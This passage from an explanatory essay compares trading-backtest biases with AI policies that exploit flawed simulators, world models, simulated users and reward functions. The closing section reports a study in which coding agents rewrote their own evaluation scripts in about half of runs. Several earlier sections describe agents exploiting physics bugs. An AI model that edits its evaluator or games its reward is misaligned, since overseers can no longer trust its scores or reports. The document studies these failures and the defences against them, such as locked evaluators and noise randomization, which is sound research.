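| Beta | 0.00001323 | 1 | Better |
| Sharpe ratio | 3.486 | 31 | About the same |
| Sortino ratio (counts only downward swings) | 5.843 | 48 | About the same |
| Stability (how steadily the account grows) | 0.8895 | 18 | About the same |

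Quantopian computed the Sharpe ratio without subtracting a risk-free rate. Dividing the return by the volatility gives 0.0003249/0.00009459 ≈ 3.4, close to the displayed figure. A fund that returned 10% with a volatility of 2.9% would have the same ratio. The entry ranked a respectable 31st on this measure despite its negligible return, because its volatility was even smaller. Its tiny positions also put it first on three other measures. It ranked badly only on return, which counted for one seventh of the score.

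The user argued that Quantopian should have subtracted the risk-free rate, then about 1.05%. The ratio becomes

(0.0003249 − 1.05) / 0.00009459 ≈ −11,097

The size of this number is as meaningless as the original 3.4, because the denominator is still close to zero. But the negative sign means the strategy earned less than government debt. Leaving the risk-free rate out can also be justified. If a simulator pays no interest on idle cash, the profit of a fully hedged portfolio already excludes the safe return, so subtracting that return would deduct it twice. Even then, the contest should not have rewarded shrinking the positions.

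Other users had noticed the incentive. Rhodes, in *Optimizing an algo to maximize contest score*, asked whether to cut his positions to a tenth or even a hundredth of their size, and whether some leaders were doing this. *Quantopian Contest Criteria & High Risk, High Reward Algos* (2017) describes the opposite problem, in which two entries by one user ranked very poorly with annualized returns of 704% and 1,299%.

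The leader vanished from the leaderboard, apparently disqualified, but the user counted several similar entries still in the top 50. Quantopian then replaced the ranks with a new score, the sum over all days of

daily return / max(annual volatility over the last 63 trading days, 2%)

The 2% floor keeps the denominator from approaching zero. An entry that returns 5% a year with 4% volatility scores about 5/4 = 1.25 a year. The old leader would have scored 0.0003249/2 ≈ 0.00016. Quantopian's *A New Contest is Coming* also addressed the problem more directly by requiring total positions of at least 0.8 times the account's value.

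The first version of the new score also had a bug: it calculated volatility over the whole backtest instead of the last 63 days, so a long period of low volatility could have hidden a later increase. Quantopian corrected this in January 2018, and the code in its later contest tutorial uses the last 63 days.

The volatility floor also affected honest entrants. In *Simulating high leverage execution of Q low volatility market neutral strategy*, one user withheld a strategy because its volatility was below 2%, and another felt pushed to concentrate on fewer shares to get above the floor.

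The tactic worked because of a fault in the scoring formula, like the drone's missing battery. The entry could have earned the same tiny return with the same tiny volatility in a real account. Duke University's *And the winners of the 2022 Duke FinTech Trading Competition are…* describes two traders who got extreme Sharpe ratios from a return of roughly 2% a year with almost no volatility.

### Costs, slippage and market impact

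A faulty fill model, by contrast, is a flaw in the simulator itself, like an error in a physics engine. A backtest that assumes trades cost nothing and fill at the last recorded price overstates the returns of every strategy, most of all those that trade often.

Real traders pay commissions, fees and the spread, which is the gap between the highest price a buyer currently offers (the bid) and the lowest price a seller accepts (the ask). Slippage is the difference between the price a trader expected and the price they got. Some of it is market impact, which happens when a large order uses up the best offers and pushes the price against the trader.

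Suppose a strategy earns 0.8% a month before costs, and swapping one holding for another costs 1% of its value. If the strategy replaces 20% of its holdings each month, trading costs 0.2% and the strategy earns 0.6%. If it replaces 90%, trading costs 0.9% and the strategy loses 0.1%. A search that ignores costs would rank both versions equally.

In *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and Their Trading Costs* (2016), Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov studied how trading costs affect strategies based on published predictors of share returns. Costs reduced every strategy's profit. Most strategies that replaced less than half their holdings each month still earned a significant profit when designed to limit trading, but few of the faster ones did. The most effective way to reduce costs was to set a stricter standard for buying a share than for keeping one.

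Quantopian's backtester included trading costs. It ran on Zipline, open-source software that checks after each step whether enough shares traded to fill an order, then adds a commission and adjusts the price for slippage. According to a reply in the thread *Limit buy order not filled*, the default was to fill orders no earlier than the minute after they were placed, at a price 0.05% worse than the close of the minute in which they filled.

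Another slippage model that users shared raised the price of a purchase according to its share of the minute's trading volume:

price increase = 0.1 × (share of volume)² × price

The model capped an order at 2.5% of the volume, and an order of that size raised the purchase price by only 0.006%. A common rule of thumb instead estimates the increase by multiplying a stock's daily volatility by the square root of the order's fraction of the day's volume. For a trader who takes 2.5% of the volume all day in a stock with 2% daily volatility, this gives 2% × √0.025 ≈ 0.3%, about 50 times as much. The simulated cost was so low partly because each purchase left the next minute's price unchanged.

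### The disputed limit orders

A limit order is an instruction to buy at or below a stated price, or sell at or above one. In the thread *That's funny, 0% drawdown*, two users, Blue Seahawk and Quant Trader, showed backtests that rose with almost no declines. Both strategies used limit orders, and other users suspected that the fill model was producing these results.

Joakim Arvidsson explained how the fill model could create a profit. Suppose the bid is $10.00, the ask is $10.01 and 8,000 shares trade in a minute. The model fills an order at the traded price for up to 2.5% of that volume, or 200 shares. A program that buys 200 shares at the bid and sells them at the ask makes $2 before commissions, and it can try again every minute. In a real market, other traders' orders at the same price may be filled first. A buy order is also most likely to fill when many people are selling, which is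 often just before the price falls further.

Both authors disputed this, saying they had used the default costs. Quant Trader traded only twice a week and reported that the strategy still worked, though less well, under a stricter slippage model. Arvidsson conceded that such infrequent trading made his explanation less likely, but he remained skeptical. Blue Seahawk said a similar program had roughly quadrupled a real account in eight months with a broker that charged no commission. Unlike the backtest, that account had drawdowns, and nobody in the thread could check the claim.

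Quant Trader also shared an older program to illustrate how a strategy might collect the spread. With commissions and slippage turned off, it made 129,728 trades at an average profit of 25 cents. When another user restored the default costs, it lost money steadily. Two users tried versions of it in paper trading and got dismal results. This shows how fragile such profits are, but the program was not one of the two in dispute. Neither author published the disputed code, so the thread does not prove that they exploited the fill model.

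In a separate complaint, *Limit Orders Inaccurate in Backtest*, Rob reported that the simulator filled limit orders at the market price after that price had crossed the limit. If a buy order waits at $10.00 and the price drops from $10.05 to $9.95 within a minute, a real order would normally fill at $10.00 on the way down. By his account, the simulator could fill it at $9.95, understating the cost by 5 cents a share. The stricter model that Quant Trader tried corrected this by filling such orders at the limit price. A reply in *Limit order trigger condition and fill price with daily data* warned, "The backtester is not reality," and advised skepticism of any strategy that depends on the exact fill price.

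### Exploit, complaint, rule change

Quantopian usually changed its rules after an entrant had benefited from a gap in them. It added the beta measure after the first winner had profited from a rising market, and the consistency measure after seeing coin-flip entries. Disqualifying the near-zero leader removed one entry, but the incentive remained until the scoring changed.

Users helped by checking the leaderboard, since a rival's undeserved rank lowered their own. They had less reason to report errors in their own favor. Quantopian's *July Contest Rules Update* asked entrants to report wrong prices that had hurt their scores without causing a trade. Like the uneven review of backtests, this would tend to leave errors that improved results uncorrected.

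Closing gaps also excluded some legitimate strategies. The 2018 rules required entries to replace at least 5% of their holdings a day on average, because a program that seldom trades takes longer to evaluate. This requirement ruled out strategies based on quarterly data. Entries also had to place orders through a particular tool, which Blue Seahawk said gave an error if any limit orders were open. If so, the rule kept many limit-order strategies out of the contest, whether or not they exploited the fill model.

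In May 2019, Quantopian reported that about 6% of contest entrants had licensed a program to the company, far more than before, and that it had allocated over $200 million to users' programs. These figures show that entries fit Quantopian's requirements better, but not that they made money. Early in 2020, Quantopian shut down its main investment strategy after two years, citing difficult market conditions, and returned investors' money.

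The company took the community platform down on November 14, 2020. Fawcett called the attempt to crowdsource profitable strategies "a moonshot", according to eFinancialCareers' *Howls of pain as quant site 'unexpectedly' shuts down* (2020). He did not say how much of the disappointing performance came from overfitted programs and how much from the market.

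## Policies trained in physics simulators and world models

A backtest replays recorded prices, and its fill model calculates only what happens to the trader's own orders, whereas a physics simulator has to calculate everything that follows from an action, including actions its builders did not anticipate. Robot developers use these simulators to train policies, the rules by which a robot chooses its next action, because simulated falls don't damage the robot. Since the 1990s, they have reported policies that exploit the simulated physics. In some newer systems, the simulator is itself a neural network trained on recordings, which makes its errors harder to find by reading the code.

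### Early physics exploits

In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks. A program scored each creature on how well it swam, jumped or walked, and the highest scorers produced altered offspring. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers, describes creatures that swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts.

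The cause was the Euler method, a simple way to calculate motion. It advances time in short steps and assumes that speeds and forces stay constant within each step. A weight bouncing on a spring shows how this can create energy. If the weight's natural frequency is ω and each step lasts h seconds, every step multiplies its energy by

1 + ω²h²

A real spring without friction would keep its energy constant. With ωh = 0.01, the simulated weight gains about 1% in energy over 100 steps, which few people would notice. If it vibrates ten times as fast, it gains 170% over the same 100 steps. Ordinary movements still look right despite such errors, but a search for speed favors the rapid twitches that gain the most energy.

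Sims's jumpers benefited from a separate bug in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air when it knocked two of its own corners together in a certain way.

Cheney and colleagues later evolved the bodies of soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The search produced bodies with so few cells, and therefore such long steps, that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed these cells back up, which added energy that let the robots vibrate across the floor. Because the body's design determined the simulator's accuracy, the search could increase the simulator's error as well as exploit it.

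Fixing one flaw in a simulator may only expose another. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed their energy model to prevent this, but the next result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Karl Sims also bred tall, rigid creatures that earned a high speed score by falling over. The flaw was in the score rather than the simulated physics, since a real tower would fall over too. Similarly, a Quantopian entry rose in the rankings by shrinking its positions. Researchers remember and submit such stories because they are surprising, so a collection of them doesn't show how often searches exploit simulated physics.

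### Box surfing after 380 million games

A long search can find flaws that a shorter one misses. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Both teams could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place.

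After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and by about 110 million the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the playing area. The researchers expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them.

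That movement rule had been in place since the first game, so hundreds of millions of games without box surfing did not prove that the physics was sound.

Dharna and colleagues describe two more exploits from the same project. An early version had no outer boundary, so hiders picked up a wall and ran backward behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Hiders later learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

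Competition between the teams gave some protection, since the hiders responded to box surfing by locking every box before they built a shelter. The hiders' reward kept falling anyway, probably because teams of one or two did not have time to lock all the boxes. Competition counters only flaws that hurt the other team, and it gives neither team a reason to move as it would in a real room.

Software around the simulator can have flaws too. In a project described by Dharna and colleagues, researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the game StarCraft II, and the agents' rewards rose as hoped. When the researchers watched the battles, they found that the agents were leaving the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over the fighting.

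### Noise that a controller can't rely on

Robotics researchers were already testing a defense in the 1990s: adding noise to the simulator. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, from measurements of its sensors and motors. They evolved small neural networks to steer the robot in two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving toward a lamp.

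They ran each task with no noise, with the noise level they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that level. After five runs at each setting, they loaded the resulting networks onto the robot. The table shows the networks' average scores out of 10 for behavior quality in simulation and for how closely the real robot matched it.

| Task | Noise in the simulator | Quality in simulation | Match with the real robot |
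|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Driving to the lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Driving to the lamp | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Driving to the lamp | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise did best in every comparison. The researchers scored by eye, and each average covers only five networks, so the individual failures are more informative than the size of the differences.

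One network evolved in a simulator without noise circled the room by turning exactly 90 degrees at each corner. The real robot's turns varied, so it drifted off its path, and it hit objects because the network did not use the sensors on one side.

A network evolved with double noise had the opposite problem. It used two light sensors, one on each side, and when the robot faced the lamp, each received slightly too little light to register. In simulation, the heavy noise occasionally raised both readings together, which drove the robot forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

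A search can thus exploit noise that follows the same rule in every trial, like any other feature of the simulator. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed changing the simulator between trials instead. Suppose a designer knows only that a sensor returns some value between 0 and 13, but the simulator has to produce particular values. A controller can come to depend on the 7 if the simulator always returns 7, or on the scatter if it always scatters values over the whole range. If the simulator switches between such rules from one trial to the next, a controller that does well in every trial can depend only on the known range.

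Jakobi's method varies such arbitrary features widely. It makes only small changes to features based on real measurements, so that controllers learn to tolerate small inaccuracies. In the notation used for backtests, the method turns part of the recurring error bᵢ into chance error εᵢ, which averages out over a candidate's trials. Any error common to all versions of the simulator remains in bᵢ.

To test the method, Jakobi had a Khepera robot drive down the stem of a T-shaped maze, pass a lamp on one side, and turn toward that side at the junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code. It treated the maze walls as an endless corridor, which is all the robot's short-range sensors can detect in most places. It made the sensor readings at the junction unreliable. Controllers that consistently did well in this crude simulator also worked on the real robot.

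The method depends on the designer identifying every arbitrary feature, and Jakobi warned that these can be hard to spot. With too much variation, no controller succeeds. Researchers now use the term "domain randomization" for the general approach of varying a simulator's settings during training.

### An agent trained in a copy of Doom

Writing a simulator by hand takes time, and some settings are too complicated to simulate this way. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a world model, a learned copy of a scene from the video game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

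Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which an agent moved at random. They used these recordings to train one network to compress each video frame into 64 numbers and a second, the world model, to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary search then tuned the 1,088 settings of a simple controller to keep the agent alive, using only the world model's copy of the game.

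In early experiments, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters in the simulated copy of the game from firing at all in some playthroughs. When a fireball began to form, the controller made it vanish by moving, which cannot be done in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the copy was easy to exploit. First, a learned model is least accurate in situations that are rare in its training data, and a search for high scores can lead the controller there. Second, the controller received the world model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it calculates the next frame. This gave the controller something like access to the game engine's memory, which a human player can't see, so it could learn which movements pushed that memory into a harmless state.

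Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was again noise. The world model gives probabilities for several possible continuations, such as a monster firing or holding still, and the copy picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the copy almost always picks the most likely continuation. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. In the table, the figures after ± show the spread.

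| Temperature | Score in the copy | Score in the real game | Copy minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, and the best earlier entry on a public leaderboard scored 820.

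At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the copy never fired, whatever the agent did. Nearly every controller could survive to the end, so the search could not separate good controllers from bad ones, and the one it selected did no better in the real game than random movement. This failure differs from the vanishing fireballs, which occurred only when the agent moved in particular ways.

Raising the temperature helped with both problems. Monsters began to fire, so controllers that could dodge scored higher. Tricks that relied on steering the hidden state became unreliable, because the same movement no longer led to the same result. At a temperature of 1.15, the copy was harder than the real game, with less predictable fireballs and occasional deaths for no visible reason. The controller did better in the real game.

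At 1.30, the copy was so difficult that the controller learned less. Its scores in the real game were lower on average but varied much less from game to game, which suggests more cautious play.

Scores in the copy fall with every increase in temperature, so a developer who chose the temperature by those scores would have picked 0.10, the worst setting in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controllers without the real game but needed it to choose among the controllers.

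### Estimating the gap before using a real robot

Muratore and colleagues looked for a way to judge, from simulation alone, whether a policy is ready for a real robot. They describe the simulator by a probability distribution over uncertain quantities such as masses, friction and delays. Let J(θ) be the average performance of policy θ over the whole distribution. The optimality gap of a candidate policy c is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy:

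G(c) = max J(θ) − J(c)

Nobody can compute this exactly, because it involves infinitely many simulators. The method replaces J with Ĵₙ, the average over a random sample of n simulators:

Ĝₙ(c) = max Ĵₙ(θ) − Ĵₙ(c)

On average, the estimate is too high by the simulation optimization bias from the first section, and this bias shrinks as n grows. Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a catapult that stands on either Mars or Venus. The task is to set the spring for the lowest possible flight without knowing which planet the catapult is on. With 30 random draws, the estimated gap was 4.97 meters and the true gap was 4.23 meters.

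The training procedure uses the estimate as a stopping rule:

1. Draw a random set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several fresh sets. On each, train a reference policy that starts from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on the reference's own simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference does.
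4. Average these differences and compute an upper confidence limit. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise start again with more simulators.

If further training on fresh simulators barely improves on the candidate, the candidate probably did not depend on quirks of the simulators it was trained on. The check takes a lot of computing time. With ten reference policies, each trained on as many simulators as the candidate, only one eleventh of the training data goes into the policy that the robot will use. The estimate also assumes that training finds very good reference policies, and poor ones make the candidate look better than it is.

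Muratore and colleagues tested the result on two machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its center, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed every trial with the pole and all but two with the ball. Policies trained with randomized simulators mostly succeeded, without training on real data.

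This is good evidence for randomization but weaker evidence for the stopping rule. EPOpt, a rival method that randomizes the simulator but has no stopping rule, also transferred to the real machines in most cases.

The estimate covers only differences among simulators in the chosen distribution. All the policies had more trouble with the real pole than with the simulated one, and Muratore and colleagues suspect effects that their simulator left out, such as wear on a plastic gear. If no simulator in the distribution includes a worn gear, the candidate and reference policies share the error, and the estimated gap can be small even when the real gap is large. Checking a trading strategy with a second backtest has the same weakness if both backtests use the same fill model.

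Searching on real hardware avoids the simulator but can still produce false successes. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved an electronic circuit that was supposed to produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles a second. One circuit earned a near-perfect score by working as a radio. It picked up signals from computers in the laboratory that looked steady during the two milliseconds when the program measured them. The experiment used one laboratory to represent every place where someone might want to use the circuit.

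### When a world model must rank some policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a sufficiently good world model could rule out exploitation. Let T be the real rules by which actions lead to new situations, and T′ the world model's version. The value of policy π is J_T(π) in reality and J_T′(π) in the model. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

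J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

A world model is exploitable when one of two policies does better in reality and the other does better in the model. This definition adapts the one Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking, in which the rules stay fixed and the true reward and a substitute reward rank two policies in opposite orders. The paper on world models proves that whenever a world model is exploitable, some substitute reward would also reverse the ranking of the same two policies under the real rules. The converse is false. If the reward depends only on the action taken, and each policy chooses its actions without regard to the situation, a bad reward can still be hackable, but no error about where actions lead can change the value of any of these policies.

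The main theorem says that exploitation is unavoidable under these conditions:

- There are finitely many situations and at least two actions, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones.
- The set of policies includes some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities.
- Neither reality nor the model gives every policy the same value.
- Reality and the model do not rank all the policies identically.

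The last condition does not assume the conclusion, because two rankings can differ only in that one has ties where the other does not. The theorem rules out that case.

If a small change to a policy improves it in reality but worsens it in the model, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If even one small region of policies contains no such change, the mathematical form of the value functions forces the rankings in the model and in reality to agree everywhere.

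The title slightly overstates the result, because a model can be inaccurate and still rank every policy correctly. Restricting the search to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best. It holds too for the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in the same situation. For a finite list of policies, the paper finds no general guarantee in either direction.

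The theorem does not establish how large a reversal is, so the two policies might differ by only a trillionth of a point. The paper expresses doubt that small, rare reversals matter in practice. The theorem also does not show that a search will find the reversed pair or end with a bad policy. The proof covers only finitely many situations, so it does not yet apply to most robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously.

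To deal with size, the paper calls a pair ε-exploitable if both differences in the definition exceed ε. It then derives a safe horizon, a planning length within which no reversal can be that large. Assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next situations, over all situations and actions. The safe horizon is

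H = ( (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ) / 2

The planning length is 1/(1 − γ) steps, where a reward's weight is multiplied by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, it is 10 steps.

Suppose the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability (δ = 0.01) and a developer tolerates reversals of up to 1 point, the maximum reward for a single step. Then the planning length is H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. Planning 101 steps ahead with the same tolerance requires δ = 0.0001. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model 100 times as accurate.

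For the Doom scene, the formula requires δ to be below about 0.00015, assuming one point per step survived, a planning length of 750 steps and a tolerance of 75 points. Ha and Schmidhuber's model could not keep track of the number of monsters, yet its controller still beat the leaderboard at the right temperature. A model can therefore be useful far outside the range the formula guarantees.

The guarantee covers the worst case, and typical errors may do much less harm. The paper compares the bound with actual reversals in small examples with three situations and a planning length of 10 steps. One model with δ = 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66 points, against a bound of 8.79. Another model was more accurate, with δ = 0.64, but its largest reversal was 4.35 points. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a search could gain from a model's errors, because the gain depends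 on whether those errors favor the wrong policies.

### Defenses in learned world models

One defense, based on the safe horizon, is to plan fewer steps ahead when the model is poor. Jiang and colleagues gave similar advice in 2015 for models trained on little data. But a short-sighted policy may miss actions whose benefits come late.

Other methods discourage the agent from entering regions where the model is uncertain. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes MOReL, a 2020 method that ends the simulated episode whenever the agent reaches such a region, so the agent gains nothing by going where data are scarce. Robust planning is a broader version of the same idea. The developer specifies a range of plausible models, and the search looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across them.

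Both approaches need the uncertainty estimate to reflect the true rules, or at least the model's doubts about them. But a model can be confident and wrong. The driving models that failed to predict collisions half a second before impact would be dangerous in this way if they were also confident of a safe outcome. Ha and Schmidhuber note that uncertainty estimates reduce exploitation but do not prevent it.

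Another suggested remedy for harder tasks is to train the agent in the copy, run it in the real environment, add what happens there to the world model's training data, and repeat. An agent that had learned to make fireballs vanish would get hit in the real game, and training on the recordings would teach the world model that those movements don't stop fireballs. Some older methods also deliberately send the agent into situations where the model's predictions are uncertain, to learn from them.

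This is the only one of these defenses that can correct an error nobody suspected, but it requires real attempts, which the simulator was supposed to avoid. A failed attempt in a video game wastes a few seconds, but Muratore and colleagues warn that a policy that exploits its simulator can damage a real robot.

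## Which backtest biases have counterparts in AI

The table compares seven backtest biases by where the false score came from and what would have exposed it. It also grades the AI counterpart of each bias as strong, partial or weak. A strong counterpart has the same mechanism as the backtest bias, and a search has gained from it in at least one case. A partial counterpart meets only one of these conditions. A weak counterpart resembles the backtest bias mainly in its result.

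| Bias | Chance or fixed flaw? | Does harder search enlarge it? | Would fresh data from the same simulator reveal it? | AI counterpart | Grade and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | Fixed flaw | Usually | No | Coding agents that look up the known fix; models that remember the test period | Strong: later information reaches the decision |
| Survivorship | Fixed flaw | Yes, if some candidates fail more often than others | No | World models trained on few crashes; training that skips cut-off answers | Partial: same gap in the data, but little proof that a search used it |
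| Selection | Chance | Yes, slowly | Yes | Agents that reuse a validation set; private leaderboard variants | Strong: same arithmetic, though the errors are often smaller |
| Unrealistic execution | Fixed flaw | Yes | No | Policies that exploit simulated physics | Strong: the simulator miscalculates what an action leads to |
| Absent market response | Fixed flaw | Yes | No | Simulated users | Partial: they do react, but not as people would |
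| Badly built score | Fixed flaw, in the score | Yes | No | Rewards that leave out part of the task | Strong: same fault |
| Changed market conditions | Neither: the backtest may be right about its own period | Sometimes | No, unless the data come from a later period | Deployment that differs from the sandbox | Weak: most of the difference exists from the first day, and no rivals compete the gain away |

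A harder search changes which candidate wins, but not the error in any one candidate's score. The amount that luck adds to the best score grows slowly with the number of trials. A fixed flaw, however, may add nothing to the best score for a long time and then add its full amount at once, as when the hide-and-seek agents discovered box surfing.

### Simulated markets and simulated users

Recorded prices do not react to a simulated order. To examine what this leaves out, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, replayed recorded orders from one morning and inserted a single purchase twice the size of the best available offer. The price jumped, then drifted back toward its recorded path because the later recorded orders were unaffected by the purchase.

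They then placed a large order in an artificial market of 100 simple trading programs that respond to current prices. They ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the order and once without. This time the price settled at a new level. A strategy that splits a large purchase into many small ones could therefore look cheaper in the replay than in a market that reacts.

Nobody can run a real market twice, so Balch and colleagues could not tell which version was more realistic. They warn that a learning strategy might exploit price patterns that a responsive market would remove, but they did not train one to test this.

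Developers of customer-service agents have a similar problem simulating people. An agent that changes flight bookings needs a customer to talk to, and in most training and testing a second language model plays that part. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compares simulated customers with 451 people on τ-bench, a test of airline and retail agents, keeping the agent and the 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose language models as customers, up to 77.8%.

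The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones because they tended to give all the details at once and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. In a small trial where a simulator's prompt described these differences, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

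Simulated users can understate an agent's performance as well as overstate it. Zhou and colleagues found that agents had lower success rates with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, which they attribute to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users overstated success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. In *UserRL* (2025), agents tended to do better with five PhD students than with simulated users, partly because the students sometimes gave hints despite instructions not to leak answers.

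*LOGIGEN* (2026) gives evidence that training can exploit a simulated user. In one experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer at a temperature of either 0.1, which makes its replies predictable, or 1.0, which makes them varied. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score never fell with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, so testing it in new conversations with the training simulator would not have revealed the problem.

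The agent trained with varied replies earned less reward but eventually did better when GPT-4.1 played the customer. The Doom controllers also transferred better after training at a higher temperature. *LOGIGEN* suggests that the agent trained with a predictable customer learned phrases that drew hints from it. The scores fit this explanation but do not prove it, and GPT-4.1 is also a simulated user.

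Making simulated users less helpful is different from making them more varied. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced about 40% of the sentences in users' replies with a note that they were inaudible. On retail tasks, these gaps lowered the success rate of an agent trained with fully audible users from 53.9% to 41.2%. An agent trained with the same gaps did no better when tested with them, succeeding on 39.2% of tasks. On a set of booking tasks with the gaps, the two agents scored 74.6% and 74.8%.

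Random gaps remove information the agent needs, while varied replies mainly remove patterns it could exploit. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask for missing details five times as often, but changed their success rate by no more than about two points. For the booking tasks, Bao and colleagues changed the training method to give credit for individual steps, which raised a smaller model's success rate with partly inaudible users from 72.0% to 76.8%.

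The experiment with real customers also showed that τ-bench's score is badly built. The benchmark gives a reward if the final database matches the expected one. People judged 33% of the rewarded conversations to be failures or only partial successes, and 71% of the unrewarded ones to be successes. They may have misjudged some conversations, since a customer can be pleased with a refund that company policy forbids. Still, training on this reward would teach an agent to produce the expected database, whether or not that helps the customer.

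### From sandbox to deployment

Changed market conditions have one close AI parallel in the flight-delay programs, which did worse on the following year's flights. For most agents, though, the sandbox differs from the real setting even before conditions change. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem robot developers already know and divides the gap into four parts: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how those actions change the situation, and how it earns reward.

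*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, illustrates the third part. Its 42 sandboxes have tools that behave predictably, and nothing changes during a task unless the agent changes it. In such a sandbox, an agent could check that a seat is free and book it much later, because no other customer would take it. A real deployment may connect the agent to dozens of independent systems, some of which partly fail.

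Real requirements also change over time, which is closer to the trader's problem. *AlphaEval* (2026) collects 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents and keeps the vague instructions and mixed file types of the original work. It points out that researchers build a benchmark once, while a company's standard for good work changes with its business.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes something close to a backtest of a model's behavior. An unreleased model continues recorded conversations, and another language model simulates its tools' responses. The predictions were least accurate where the rebuilt environment poorly matched real use. Letting the unreleased model act on live systems would remove that mismatch but could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

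A sandbox does not need to be realistic for every purpose. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that comparing models requires matched conditions, and that sandboxes and live tests provide complementary evidence. An unrealistic sandbox can still be used to compare models if its errors affect them all about equally. The leaked bug fixes affected some coding models more than others and changed their ranking.

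### Agents that edit their own scoring code

A trading rule cannot edit its backtester, but an agent with access to files may be able to rewrite the program that scores it.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents tamper with their evaluation or use test data during training. Each agent had to improve a program that predicts credit risk, classifies images or judges whether a sentence is positive. The agents could edit every file in their workspace, including the evaluation script. The prompt asked for a better score and did not mention tampering. Agents changed or tried to change the evaluation script in about half of the runs. The logs showed no attempts to use test data during training.

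Locking the evaluator means computing the score with a clean copy that the agent can't reach. This reduced successful tampering to zero but increased median run time by 25% to 31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the full set of protections added only about 2%, so most of the extra time came from how the agents worked, including repeated evaluations.

Locking the evaluator prevents only one kind of cheating. A scripted attacker still trained on test data in every run when only the evaluator was locked, and it tampered with the score in every run when only the test data was blocked. Using both protections stopped it.

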